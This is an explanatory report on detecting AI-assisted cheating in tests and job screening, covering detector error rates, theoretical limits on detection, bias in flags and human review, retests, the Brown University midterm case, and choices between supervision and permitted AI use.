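In practice, checks tend to flag some of the same people, so they flag fewer people in total than independent checks would. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, one for each AI model, and flagged an abstract if any detector did. Independent detectors would have flagged 20.6% of the human-written abstracts. These detectors actually flagged 11.9%, which is still about one in eight.

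Checking several answers from the same person has a similar effect. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero, on its loosest setting, flagged 1.6% of essays from 2022 but 6.8% of applicants, because each applicant had submitted several essays. A vendor's per-document error rate may therefore be much lower than the risk each candidate faces. For a set of ten word problems, the assessor needs the false positive rate for the whole set.

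One remedy is to set the thresholds so that all the checks together flag only 1% of honest candidates. Ten independent checks would each need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, so they would miss more AI-done work. Nakajima and Mizuno recalibrated their 23 detectors as a single screen in this way. It still caught 99.3% of rewrites for the median model, but missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's.

Another option is to require at least two flags before reviewing anyone. With ten independent checks, each with a 1% false positive rate, this would send 0.4% of honest candidates to review. It protects them much less if a single paste can set off two checks.

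### The limit on any detector

Better software can't remove all of these errors, because some honest and AI-done sessions leave the same record. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) explains a mathematical limit on detection that Sadasivan and colleagues derived for text. The limit applies equally to keystrokes, times or any other data.

The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between honest and AI-done work, which is the largest difference in how often any pattern in the data appears in the two groups. If the most revealing pattern appears in 80% of AI-done sessions and 30% of honest ones, TV is 0.5. TV is 0 when the groups are identical and 1 when they never overlap.

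A detector's flags are themselves a pattern, so the gap between its two rates can't exceed TV:

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

Averaging this limit over all false positive rates, and remembering that no true positive rate can exceed 100%, gives the limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.5, the highest possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125, or 0.875. A detector can reach this limit when half of the AI-done sessions contain something that never occurs in honest work, half of the honest sessions contain something that never occurs in AI-done work, and the remaining sessions in both groups look exactly alike. If someone picks one session from each group at random, both will come from the identical halves a quarter of the time. The detector has to guess on those pairs and gets half of them wrong, so it ranks seven in eight of all pairs, or 87.5%, correctly.

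Even this ideal detector could catch at most 51% of AI-done work at a 1% false positive rate. Real data are usually less favourable, so the best achievable AUROC may be well below the limit.

Nobody knows the TV for a real applicant pool, and it depends on what the assessor records. For keystroke logs, it may be small if many candidates put a chatbot's ideas into their own words. If TV were 0.1, no detector could have an AUROC above 0.595 or catch more than 11% of cases at a 1% false positive rate, however much training data it had. Adding a different kind of evidence, such as a live question about the bug, could raise these limits.

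Chakraborty and colleagues are more optimistic because small differences accumulate over many samples. Suppose a pattern appears in 55% of AI-done answers and 45% of honest ones, giving a TV of 0.1. With ten independent answers per person, TV rises to 0.24, and with a hundred it rises to 0.68. This helps in identifying an automated social media account from hundreds of posts. A screening task has far fewer answers, and they aren't independent. A candidate who drafts on paper will probably do so for all ten questions, so more answers would be further evidence of the habit but not of where the ideas came from.

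### Who gets the false flags

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between groups, such as the twelvefold gap between Duolingo's false positive rates for Eastern Asia and Northern America. The gap is easy to miss because Niu and colleagues report true negative rates (the share of honest responses that the detector clears), which differ by less than three percentage points.

| Region | True negative rate | False flags per 10,000 honest responses |
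|---|---|---|
| Eastern Asia | 97.21% | 279 |
| Southern Asia | 98.51% | 149 |
| Western Asia | 99.50% | 50 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 99.51% | 49 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 99.68% | 32 |
| South-eastern Asia | 99.69% | 31 |
| Northern America | 99.77% | 23 |

Eastern and Southern Asia together account for 47% of the test takers in these seven regions and would receive roughly 83% of the false flags.

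Human review may widen the gap in false flags between groups of test takers. For *When Machines Mislead* (2025), Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee planted false copy-typing alerts among Duolingo's real ones. Reviewers initially rejected 68% of the planted alerts for Western test takers but only 18% for Chinese test takers. The difference narrowed after Duolingo revised its guidelines.

Few assessors could detect such a difference in their own data. With 100 honest sessions from each region, they would expect about three false flags for Eastern Asia and none for Northern America, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Setting a separate threshold for each nationality may be unlawful discrimination. An assessor could instead set one threshold for everyone, strict enough to keep false flags acceptably low in the group that gets the most, but the detector would then miss more AI-done work in every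 group.

**Second-language writers.** The best-known evidence is a Stanford study, publicised by the American digital rights group CDT (2023), in which text detectors falsely flagged 61% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. The finding is now mainly of historical interest because the study was small and the detectors have changed.

Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, tested 16 publicly available detectors on 41,743 essays by American school students. Most detectors were more likely to misclassify English learners' essays, but usually by a small margin. Seven detectors misclassified essays by non-White English learners significantly more often than other essays, and one did so for White English learners. Sample size may explain part of this difference, since the study had 9,443 essays from non-White learners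 and 1,221 from White learners. More accurate detectors tended to be less biased, and the most accurate one gave English learners and other students almost the same average score.

Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero's false positive rate was higher for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. Applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than schoolchildren who are still learning it, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

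Permitted editing can also lead to flags. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tested detectors on human texts to which an AI model had made "extremely minor" edits. GPTZero flagged 65% of them and Pangram, another commercial detector, flagged 43%. Where the rules allow a language check, these would be false flags, mostly against the people who need that help. A rule that flags large pastes could have the same effect.

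**Disabled candidates.** There is much less evidence on this group. *Growth Curves and Predictors of Touch‐Typing Fluency in 12–13‐Year‐Old Students* cites a review that found only eight studies of typing by school-aged students with developmental disorders between 2008 and 2024, only two of which included students with dyslexia or related reading difficulties. Handwriting research is also inconclusive. According to *Online Indicators of Written Production*, one study found longer and more frequent pauses in children with dyslexia, while another found no difference between students with and without it.

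Longer pauses might make a copy-typing detector less likely to flag someone, since they resemble composing, but they could also make a timing rule more likely to flag them. Niu, Stowe and Isley and their colleagues did not compare error rates for disabled and non-disabled people, so we can't tell from their results which effect is larger. An employer is unlikely to find out alone, because even if 20 disabled volunteers completed the task honestly and none were flagged, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 14%. Until someone measures the rate for disabled people, an assessor has no basis for applying the general 1% figure to a candidate whose disability or assistive software affects the signal.

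## Reviewing a flag and testing the candidate again

Suppose a candidate submits a debugging reply in a single paste after 12 minutes without typing. The reply also includes a warning about an unlikely crash that chatbots often mention and people rarely do. Those two facts justify a closer look, but not yet an accusation. An assessor can work through six steps, starting with those that burden the candidate least.

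1. Save the submission, the full log, the instructions the candidate saw, and the detector's version and threshold. Suspend any automatic deletion.
2. Write down the innocent explanations that would fit, and check as many as possible without contacting the candidate. An approved adjustment may cover dictation software, or the platform may have had an outage that evening.
3. Ask a second reviewer to judge the submission without telling them about the flag.
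4. Tell the candidate what the record shows and ask how they did the task.
5. If doubt remains, retest the candidate under supervision.
6. Decide, give the candidate the reasons, and have someone new hear any appeal.

Many cases should end before the candidate hears about them, because an investigation can harm even a candidate it clears. Topaz and Bahl cite research in which students accused of paying others to do their work described the proceedings as "mess, stress and trauma".

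The saved record protects honest candidates too. A candidate who says they drafted the reply in a word processor may be able to produce a file whose edit times match the 12-minute gap, but the assessor can check this only if they still have the log. The lack of such a file is only weak evidence of AI use, since many people don't keep drafts.

### How reviewers handle false alerts

Companies that sell detectors often say that a person reviews every flag. Belzak and colleagues tested how well this works at Duolingo in 2025. In each of two experiments, they chose 170 test sessions that the copy-typing detector had not flagged and in which reviewers had found no misconduct. They attached a false copy-typing alert to each session and added the sessions to the reviewers' normal work. The reviewers, who didn't know about the experiment, watched the recordings and accepted or rejected each alert.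 The test takers kept their original scores.

In the first experiment, reviewers rejected only 50% of the false alerts, although their instructions were to treat an alert as preliminary and look for independent evidence. The guidelines listed irregular typing, unusual body movements and irregular eye movements as signs of copying. Almost anyone taking a test at home will look away from the screen at some point. Irregular typing was also the reason for the alert, so a reviewer who cited it counted the same evidence twice.

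Duolingo then removed irregular typing from the list and added the presence of an outside resource. It also told reviewers to uphold an alert only if they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. In the second experiment, reviewers rejected 71% of the false alerts.

Belzak and colleagues describe the errors as overreliance on AI signals. The errors also look like confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits an existing belief. Reviewers had previously passed all of these sessions without an alert, but once there was an alert, an ordinary glance to the side could look like reading from a second screen.

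The errors fell unevenly across nationalities.

| Test taker's nationality | False alerts rejected, old guidelines | False alerts rejected, new guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| American, Canadian or French | 68% | 87% |
| Chinese | 18% | 71% |
| Indian | 40% | 58% |

Each of these groups had only 15 to 30 people. Under the new guidelines, the gap between Chinese and Western test takers was no longer statistically significant, but the gap between Indian and Western test takers was. Belzak and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between reviewers and test takers may contribute to the gaps, since 70% of the reviewers came from the Americas or Europe.

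Biased review can multiply the bias of a detector. The Duolingo detector falsely flags 279 of every 10,000 honest responses from Eastern Asia and 23 of every 10,000 from Northern America. Reviewers would uphold about 229 of the Eastern Asian flags at the old rejection rate for Chinese test takers, and about 7 of the Northern American flags at the old Western rate. At the new rates, they would uphold about 81 and 3.

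The new guidelines may also have let more cheating through, because reviewers rejected 13% of the detector's real alerts, up from 9%. Nobody knows how many of those rejections were mistakes. The two experiments also took place months apart and used different sessions, so something besides the guidelines may have changed.

A reviewer's agreement with a flag is therefore weak evidence. Reviewers upheld 50% of false alerts under the old guidelines and 29% under the new ones. Even if they upheld every true alert, they would be only twice as likely to uphold a true alert as a false one under the old guidelines, and about 3.4 times as likely under the new ones. If the chance that a candidate copied was 50% before the review, the reviewer's agreement would raise it to at most 67% under the old guidelines or 78% under the new ones. Real false alerts may be even harder to reject than planted ones,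 because they tend to involve people whose typing is unusual.

The simplest remedy is to hide the flag from the reviewer. An assessor could mix the flagged reply with nine others and ask the reviewer which, if any, seem not to be the candidate's own work, and why. A reviewer who picks one at random will choose the flagged reply only one time in ten. The reviewer should see the text but not the log, because a large paste in the log will stand out to a person for the same reason it stood out to the software.

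Many employers reject people with much less care than this. *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) reports a survey by Greenhouse, a hiring software company. Of 500 respondents in Britain and Ireland, 89% believed they had turned away real candidates because their applications seemed fake or AI-generated. The full survey covered 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in those two countries, the US, Germany and Australia, according to *Is That Applicant Real?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026). The headline of *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* (Cawley, 2026) gives the figure as 90% and uses the word "admit" to describe the recruiters' responses.

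The 89% is a share of employers, not of rejected applicants, so the survey can't show how common wrongful rejection is. Some of these rejections may also have been correct under the employer's rules, because a real person can submit an AI-written application. The survey does show that most recruiters know their suspicions can be wrong, though Greenhouse's executives used the results to promote AI voice interviews.

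### Asking candidates to explain or change their work

A candidate can respond more usefully to a specific observation than to an accusation. For example, "Your reply arrived in one paste at 19:41. How did you write it?" gives an honest candidate something to explain, while "Did you use AI?" mostly invites a denial, whether or not the candidate used it.

The conversation can then turn to the work itself. *Code Interviews* (Kannam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Washington Python course that typically enrolled more than 200 students. On the day each of five take-home assignments was due, teaching assistants interviewed students about their programs for about five minutes each. Three assistants held interviews at the same time in each class of 30.

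In the first term, groups of three or four students discussed their programs, and each student needed two substantial contributions for full credit. The assistants gave the top mark in 76% of interviews and the second mark in the rest. In the second term, they asked pairs or individuals specific questions. They then gave the top mark 30% of the time, the second 63% and the third 7%. The specific questions seem to have separated students better, although each term had different students.

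The assistants asked students to trace what their program did with a particular input, compare their approach with a classmate's, solve the problem another way, find a bug in a supplied program, or adapt their own program to a similar problem. Adapting a program gave the assistants an especially close view of how a student worked, but it took so long that it became the only question in the final interview.

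An assessor investigating a flag usually learns more by asking the candidate to change their work than by asking them to explain it. A candidate can study a chatbot's answer beforehand and learn to explain it, but they can't memorise a response to a change they haven't seen. Assessors could ask both kinds of question in each of the three example tasks.

| Task | Explain | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching demo | "Why did you choose that analogy?" | Teach the topic to someone who thinks the loop runs only once |
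| Problem set | "What does the 12 in your second line stand for?" | Solve the problem again with one condition altered |
| Debugging advice | "How did you find the cause of the endless loop?" | Help a student whose loop stops one number too early |

Kannam and colleagues didn't test whether the interviews detect AI-done work, and nobody recorded which students had used AI. Students also knew the question types in advance and helped each other prepare. A good answer therefore shows that a candidate understands the work now, but not that they wrote it. A candidate who learned from a chatbot may pass the interview even though they broke the rule.

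Nerves can cause a poor answer. Some Washington students found individual interviews stressful and preferred to have a partner. Others thought they did better alone, including one who had pretended to follow the discussion in a group. About 40% of the students were still learning English, and the assistants noticed that language made the interviews harder for some of them. Kannam and colleagues also cite research in which women and Black and Hispanic students reported more stress before oral exams than other students.

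Anxiety seems to have a modest effect on scores in ordinary examinations. Topaz and Bahl cite a research synthesis that found a correlation of −0.24 between anxiety and achievement test scores after secondary school, which means that differences in anxiety account for about 6% of the variation in scores. Being under suspicion is probably more stressful than sitting an ordinary examination, so this figure may understate the problem. The interviewer can help by describing the format beforehand, keeping the candidate's submission on the screen and offering a hint if they get stuck, as the Washington assistants did.

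The Washington interviews took place while the work was fresh, so they don't show what people remember later. Employers usually take longer to interview candidates. Kitson reports that shortlisted candidates in the Greenhouse survey waited an average of 19 days for a first interview. By then, an honest candidate could easily have forgotten why they chose a particular example.

Failing to explain an answer can be weaker evidence of AI use after a long delay, because honest candidates forget their work. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of honest candidates and 60% of those with AI-done work can't explain their answer the next day. A failure then multiplies the odds of AI use by 6. If the figures rise to 30% and 70% after three weeks, a failure multiplies the odds by only 2.3. An assessor could measure how often honest candidates fail by having people do the task under supervision and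 interviewing them after the same delay. Letting candidates reread their work first would also make forgetting less of a problem.

### Retesting with new questions

A supervised retest gives the assessor a score to compare with the original one. Suppose a candidate solved 8 of the 10 word problems at home, then solves 10 of 20 new problems of equal difficulty in a supervised room. If the candidate can solve 80% of such problems, the expected score on the retest is 16.

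1. The standard deviation of the number correct is √(20 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 1.79.
2. The score is 16 − 10 = 6 below expectation.
3. Dividing 6 by 1.79 gives 3.4, so the score lies 3.4 standard deviations below expectation.

A candidate with a true success rate of 80% would solve 10 or fewer of the 20 retest problems only about 0.3% of the time. But this calculation ignores error in the 80% estimate. Someone who solves 70% of such problems could easily get 8 out of 10 at home, and would solve 10 or fewer in the retest about 5% of the time. If nerves lowered their rate to 65%, the chance would be 12%.

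In 2010, Guo and Drasgow proposed a test that allows for error in both scores:

Z = (unsupervised score − supervised score) ÷ √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores, which measure how imprecise each score is. In the example, the scores are 0.8 and 0.5 and their standard errors are about 0.13 and 0.11, so Z is 1.8. At a 1% false positive rate, the assessor flags the drop only if Z exceeds about 2.3. The assessor therefore doesn't flag this drop, although it looked overwhelming when the first score was treated as exact.

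Guo and Drasgow's version uses estimates of ability instead of percentages, so the two tests can contain questions of different difficulty. Aguado, Vidal and colleagues (2018), in *Cheating on Unproctored Internet Test Applications*, applied it to an English grammar test taken by job candidates at a Spanish company in 2012 and 2013. Of the 3,486 people who took the test unsupervised, 954 got far enough to take a supervised one. They answered ten questions, and anyone whose Z was above 2.32 answered 20 more.

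The test flagged 132 of the 954, or 13.8%. The extra questions cleared only five of them. The flagged candidates' average estimated ability fell from 1.81 at home to 0.32 over the 30 supervised questions. The average for everyone who took the home test was 0.98. These results predate chatbots, so the candidates who cheated must have had other help, such as a friend or a grammar book.

The researchers also checked response times, since people usually take longer on questions they find hard. In the supervised test, flagged candidates took 5.78 seconds longer per question than expected from their home scores and the difficulty of the questions. When the researchers used the supervised scores instead, the difference fell to 0.64 seconds and was no longer statistically significant. The flagged candidates were therefore working at about the speed expected of people with their lower, supervised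 scores.

This is evidence that their performance really differed between the two tests, but it doesn't establish why. An anxious or distracted person may also become slower and less accurate. Aguado and colleagues list other innocent causes of a drop, including motivation and regression to the mean. The company retested only people who had done well. Some of them had been lucky the first time and would probably score lower on the retest.

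A short retest also misses many cheaters. In simulations, the researchers' version of the test flagged between 0.2% and 2.9% of honest candidates, depending on their ability. It caught between 13% and 60% of cheaters when cheating had raised their ability estimate by one point, and between 42% and 89% when the increase was larger. Passing a ten-question retest is therefore reassuring only if AI would have made a large difference to the first score.

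Nobody had told the candidates that a retest might follow, because the company decided on it after the first stage had begun. The researchers think this may explain the high rate of flags. An earlier study they cite flagged only 1.8% of people taking a cognitive test, at a threshold that should flag 1% of honest people. Announcing the retest in advance is fairer and may also deter cheating.

### The Brown University midterm

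In spring 2026, the final exam in an economics course at Brown University served as an accidental retest of the whole class. Roberto Serrano had given his students a take-home midterm for the first time in his 34 years at Brown. He told Fortune (2026) that he wanted to spare them the stress of sitting in a classroom after a campus shooting killed two students the previous December. The midterm was closed-book and meant to take two hours, but students had an 11-hour window to complete it. Enrolment, usually about 30, reached 86 after Serrano announced the format.

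The average score was 96 out of 100. Serrano's earlier midterms had averaged between 65 and 80, and he says they were easier. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (2026), the median was 98 and 40 students had perfect scores.

The answers were also suspicious. Many students proved one result with the same convoluted argument by contradiction, although a short direct proof was standard. The Decoder reports that when Serrano put his questions into ChatGPT, it gave nearly identical answers, including the same roundabout proof. Some study partners had also handed in essentially identical papers with the same mistakes.

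Serrano announced that the final would be a supervised, closed-book, three-hour exam. If its results roughly matched the midterm's, the midterm would count. Otherwise, he would void the midterm and make the final worth 80% of the grade. Eighteen students then dropped the course and nine more skipped the final. About 22 of these 27 had scored 100 on the midterm.

The other 59 students averaged 95.7 on the midterm and 48.8 on the final, and only one improved. Serrano voided the midterm for everyone and lowered the pass mark to 40, which 19 students still missed. He said publicly that at least 50 students had used AI.

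Inside Higher Ed later published the 59 pairs of scores without names, and Topaz and Bahl analysed them. They point out that the fall in the average does not show that supervision caused it, because students also had less time, the stakes were higher and the final may have been harder. If these other changes lowered everyone's score by a similar amount, students who did better on the midterm should still have tended to do better on the final, but the correlation between the two scores was only 0.06.

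Topaz and Bahl used a permutation test to check whether a correlation of 0.06 differs from chance. They shuffled the final scores at random among the students 100,000 times, which breaks any link between a student's two results, and calculated the correlation after each shuffle. About 65% of the shuffles gave a correlation at least as far from zero as the real one, so the real pairs looked no more connected than random ones.

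With only 59 students, this test could miss a weak correlation. In simulated classes where the correlation between recorded scores was about 0.16, the test detected it only 23% of the time. At about 0.41, the low end of what the innocent explanations predict, the test detected it 93% of the time.

To test rival explanations for the Brown results, Topaz and Bahl also simulated classes in which nobody used AI. They looked for simulated classes with both a correlation no higher than 0.06 and a spread in students' score changes at least as large as Brown's, where the standard deviation was 22.8 points. The simulations matched both of Brown's average scores and allowed for the 100-point ceiling, regression to the mean and the students who left.

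| What lowered the scores in the simulation | Classes with both features |
|---|---|
| A similar drop for everyone, as from anxiety or a harder final | 0 of 2,000 |
| Drops that varied widely between students (standard deviation of 20 points) | 2 of 300 |
| A final that tested largely unrelated knowledge | 30 of 300 |
| A final that tested completely unrelated knowledge | 124 of 300 |

A similar drop in everyone's scores could reproduce the pattern only if the scores were mostly noise. When luck and other day-to-day factors accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in scores, up to 315 of 2,000 classes had both features. Few examinations are that unreliable. In pandemic-era research on 18 courses, which Topaz and Bahl cite, unsupervised scores correlated at 0.59 with the same students' supervised scores.

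Topaz and Bahl then fitted a mixture model, which treats the class's pairs of midterm and final scores as a blend of two kinds. In coupled pairs, both scores reflect the same student's knowledge, while in decoupled pairs the midterm score doesn't help predict the final score, as could happen if a chatbot answered the midterm. In the best fit, decoupled pairs had a weight of 0.965.

The 96.5% weight does not measure the share of the class that cheated. In simulated classes without any AI use, the average weight ranged from 0.16 to 0.85, depending on what had lowered the scores. When the researchers resampled the real pairs, the weight ranged from 0.64 to 1.00. A simpler model, with no link between midterm and final for anyone and no division into two kinds of pair, fitted the data at least as well.

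The scores alone can't distinguish AI use from collusion or from a final on different material. Different material is unlikely because Serrano wrote both examinations for the same course, and Topaz and Bahl know of no public report that the content differed. Given the results and the matching proofs, widespread unauthorised help is by far the most plausible explanation, and ChatGPT is its most likely source.

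Even so, the scores don't identify anyone who cheated. A student who fell from 100 to 45 had a fairly typical result for this class. They may have used ChatGPT, copied a study partner, or worked honestly and then panicked in the final. A student who used ChatGPT and then studied hard might show only a small drop. The mixture model can calculate a probability for each pair, but those 59 probabilities must average 0.965, so nearly everyone would look suspicious. Topaz and Bahl decline to report them because a ranked list would look like evidence about individuals. The 27 students who left have no second score.

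The proofs may be better evidence about individuals, because some students used the odd argument and others presumably didn't. An investigator weighing a match would need to know how often students had produced that proof in earlier years, and whether a study group had shared it. Brown's academic code committee insisted on evidence about individual students. Topaz and Bahl consider that reasonable, and note that voiding the midterm for everyone didn't depend on such evidence.

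### What standard of proof to use

An employer choosing between applicants needs a trustworthy estimate of what each person can do, so it can rely on the supervised result without establishing whether cheating caused the drop. Aguado and colleagues did this for flagged candidates, replacing the home score with the one from the supervised questions. They warn that the Z-test may not be strong enough evidence to remove someone from a selection process.

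A modest suspicion justifies a retest if the employer treats comparable candidates alike and holds everyone to the same pass mark. If a candidate scores below that mark, the employer can reject them for the score. Rejecting them for dishonesty, or recording that they cheated, is a misconduct finding and needs stronger evidence.

Many universities decide misconduct cases on the civil standard of proof, which requires the allegation to be more likely true than not (the "balance of probabilities" in Britain, or "preponderance of the evidence" in the United States). If a university using this standard punished 100 students who were each 55% likely to have cheated, about 45 of them would be innocent. Some institutions require "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard with no agreed percentage.

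The civil standard may be acceptable when the penalty is to redo one piece of work. For expulsion, or a record that could follow someone into other applications, a university should require the higher standard. It should have at least two kinds of evidence about this particular candidate that no single innocent cause would explain, and it should give the candidate a chance to answer them. A detector's flag should never be enough. Topaz and Bahl cite a 2026 comparison of four text detectors that found false positives were rare but concluded that such tools shouldn't be the only evidence in high-stakes decisions.

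If the candidate who pasted the debugging reply says they wrote it in a word processor, and then finds a similar bug without difficulty under supervision, the assessor should close the case. If the candidate can't find the second bug or explain the first, an employer has good reason to prefer someone else, but a university still has only a paste, an odd warning and a poor performance under pressure as evidence of misconduct. If the log also shows that the paste included a chatbot's offer to make the reply friendlier, which the candidate deleted before submitting, a misconduct finding becomes much easier to defend.

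## Choosing between detection, supervision and permitted AI use

Investigating a single flag can take hours and still leave the assessor unsure what happened. An assessor with hundreds of candidates may reasonably ask whether to look for AI use at all. Some educators want to keep unsupervised tasks and record how candidates produce their answers. Others prefer supervised tasks, which make hidden help harder to get. Some courses and employers allow AI and assess what candidates do with it.

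Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, has published differing advice on AI use in assessments. *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (Lodge, Bearman and colleagues, 2025), a guide that TEQSA commissioned, describes detecting AI use with certainty as "all but impossible" and advises universities to redesign assessments instead of investing mainly in detection. But in *Detecting plagiarism of AI-generated text in student assessments*, also on TEQSA's website, Guy Curtis of the University of Western Australia explains how to make take-home writing more secure.

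### Keeping take-home work and recording how candidates produce it

Curtis agrees that universities should test the most important skills under secure conditions. For other written work, he suggests that students either submit the version history that programs such as Google Docs keep, or write on a platform such as Cadmus, which logs pastes and saves the work often enough for a marker to replay the writing. Teachers can then give feedback on how a student writes as well as on the result. Login times and locations may also reveal that somebody else did the work.

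Curtis makes his strongest argument in *The two-lane road to hell is paved with good intentions* (2025), where he compares AI use with contract cheating, in which a student has someone else do the work. Contract cheating is also sometimes undetectable, but he argues that it would be absurd to permit it in some assessments for that reason. He wants universities to keep a "middle lane" of tasks that allow limited AI use.

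Curtis argues against policies like the one at the University of Sydney, which is moving all its assessments into two categories. "Secure" assessments take place in person under supervision, and "open" ones are unsupervised and allow AI. There is no category for unsupervised work with limits on AI. The university's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* argues that a restriction nobody can enforce damages the validity of the assessment.

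In *Talk is cheap*, Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025) say such restrictions create an "enforcement illusion". Many universities label tasks red, amber or green according to how much AI they allow, but have no equivalent of the police and cameras that enforce real traffic lights. They recommend changing the task itself. Times Higher Education's *Universities' AI safeguards promote 'enforcement illusion'* gives examples such as supervised essay writing and oral assessments with random questions. The agreement between these critics is weaker evidence than it seems, because Dawson and Liu also helped write the TEQSA guide, and Liu works at Sydney.

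Curtis is right that a rule can be worth having even if some people break it unnoticed, but its value depends on how many break it and how much they gain. A chatbot costs less than a ghostwriter, answers in seconds and doesn't require trusting a stranger. A ban mostly penalises the people who obey it when more than half of applicants appear to break it, as in the master's admissions study.

Process records can supply some of the missing enforcement, because a candidate can no longer paste in an answer unnoticed. But the candidate can still retype one, and logs don't record where an idea came from. Reviewing flags also takes more staff time than it first appears. In the earlier example, with 1,000 candidates, Duolingo's error rates and a 20% base rate of AI-done work, reviewing each flag for an hour would take 90 hours, and most of the AI-done work would still go unnoticed.

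The main objection to this approach is that it subjects honest people to surveillance and sometimes to false accusations. To guard against false accusations, Curtis says that a detector's score is never enough for an allegation, and that investigators should look for evidence against AI use as well as for it. However, he also lists an inability to answer questions about the work as a clear signal of AI use, which is too strong because honest candidates get nervous and forget what they wrote.

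Another way to keep take-home work is to set tasks that AI does badly. *Don't Kill the Take-Home Paper*, an opinion piece by a Harvard student (Isayan, 2026), argues that papers should use class material as the starting point for an original contribution. In Isayan's experience, chatbots either restate existing scholarship or, when pushed, make claims unrelated to it.

This may work for a while in a small seminar, but a better model can quickly catch up, as happened with Anthropic's hiring test. A task can also become too hard for the people it is meant to assess. If passing requires a contribution beyond what AI can produce, many honest first-year students will fail.

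### Moving to supervised work

Supervision deals with the problem more directly. In the ALEKS placement tests, the speed-up on word problems that pointed to AI use appeared only in unsupervised sittings. A supervised score can also determine a grade without a misconduct finding, as at Brown University, where the final exam counted in place of a suspicious take-home midterm.

Supervision affected scores even before chatbots. Topaz and Bahl cite a 2020 study of two online courses in which average exam scores were 18.6 and 13.5 percentage points lower with webcam supervision than in earlier unsupervised classes. The researchers attributed the gap to cheating, though the stress of being on camera may have contributed. A synthesis of 49 studies of ability tests found a much smaller average gap of 0.20 standard deviations. The gap was larger for questions whose answers were easy to look up online.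 AI has made far more answers easy to get, so the older average probably understates today's gap.

Princeton has moved quickly away from take-home exams. UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026) quotes an analysis of exam schedules by Princeton's student newspaper, The Daily Princetonian. Take-home finals fell 71%, from 168 in spring 2025, when they outnumbered in-person finals, to 49 in spring 2026. The economics department now gives only in-person finals.

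Some of the take-home exams may have been replaced by other unsupervised work. The number of final papers, projects and presentations rose by 61 over the year, while the number of take-home exams fell by 119. Presentations have an audience, but students usually write papers alone, with the same access to AI. The 71% drop therefore overstates how far Princeton has moved to supervised assessment.

Princeton has also changed its in-person exams. Since 1893, students had sat them without supervision and promised to report anyone they saw cheating. *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* (Bonette, 2026) reports that the faculty voted in May 2026, with one dissenter, to supervise all in-class exams from July. The proposal's stated reasons were that AI had made cheating easier and that small devices had made it harder for other students to notice. University leaders also blamed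 students' fear of being exposed online, according to WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns*.

Students were more divided than the faculty. Of 806 students surveyed, 50.1% favoured supervised exams and 44.9% opposed them. Several alumni told the magazine that the change abandoned a tradition of trust. One, a former engineering professor, recalled setting open-book exams so that nobody gained an advantage from hidden notes. That works when students would otherwise hide a formula, but a chatbot can give them the whole solution.

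Oral exams take more staff time per student than supervising a room. In *Beating AI in the Classroom*, the historian David Bell describes giving each student a 15-minute oral exam, in which he or an assistant picked terms at random and asked what they meant and why they mattered. The answers showed clearly who had learned the material, but examining 300 students this way would take 75 hours. Bell thinks it would be a big mistake to abolish term papers and take-home exams, and would give them less weight instead. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a similar compromise at the University of Pennsylvania, where Emily Hammer pairs written papers with oral exams in her seminars.

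Universities can also limit the cost by supervising less often. Lodge and colleagues compare two ways to do this. A university can require students to pass one secure task in every subject, which is quick to introduce but leaves dozens of tasks to schedule and supervise. It can instead secure only a few key points across the whole degree. This requires fewer supervised tasks, but teachers have to coordinate their courses, and it works less well for degrees with many optional subjects.

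**Access.** The essay *The off-ramp* argues that the two-lane approach will roll back inclusive education because only secure assessments will count as proof that a student deserves a degree. The worry is reasonable, since candidates at home can use familiar software, rest when they need to and avoid a difficult journey. A supervised assessment doesn't have to be a timed exam in a hall, and candidates can request adjustments, but the burden of arranging adjustments falls on the person who needs them.

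Stricter supervision could make this worse. The University of Sydney points out that manufacturers are already adding AI to glasses and hearing aids. An invigilator can't reasonably ask a deaf student to hand in a hearing aid the way they would a phone.

### How the format affects who stays in the running

Employers also have to consider that applicants can drop out. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a field experiment run from Monash University in Australia. The researchers advertised three real technology jobs in the United States in spring 2024 and received 3,296 applications. They told applicants that they had passed the first stage, then randomly assigned the next step. Some only had to click a link to confirm their interest. The rest had to do either a live Zoom interview or a recorded one with five questions and up to two minutes for each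 answer.

| Next step | Applicants | Share who continued | Share who continued, top quarter of CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click a link | 667 | 85% | 89% |
| Live online interview | 94 | 68% | 70% |
| Recorded interview | 2,535 | 40% | 40% |

Compared with no interview, the recorded interview cut the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, and the live one cut it by 17. The recorded interview put off strong applicants about as much as everyone else, so the employer couldn't assume it would have rejected the drop-outs anyway. Women were also 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview, although both were about equally likely to click the link.

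The result for live video calls is less precise because only 94 people were invited to one. Its 95% interval runs from about 59% to 77%, and the figure for the top quarter of CVs is probably based on about two dozen people. The experiment compared recordings with video calls, so an employer that requires applicants to travel to an office could lose many more than 17 in 100.

To find out why applicants left, Avery and colleagues showed each of 606 people with suitable skills one of the two invitations. Those who saw the recorded format thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% for the live format, so they expected more competition. They also rated it less fair (6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.8). People said they were much more likely to take part when told that only 3% of applicants had been invited than when told 75%. An employer that uses recordings only for a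 small shortlist should therefore tell applicants that few were invited.

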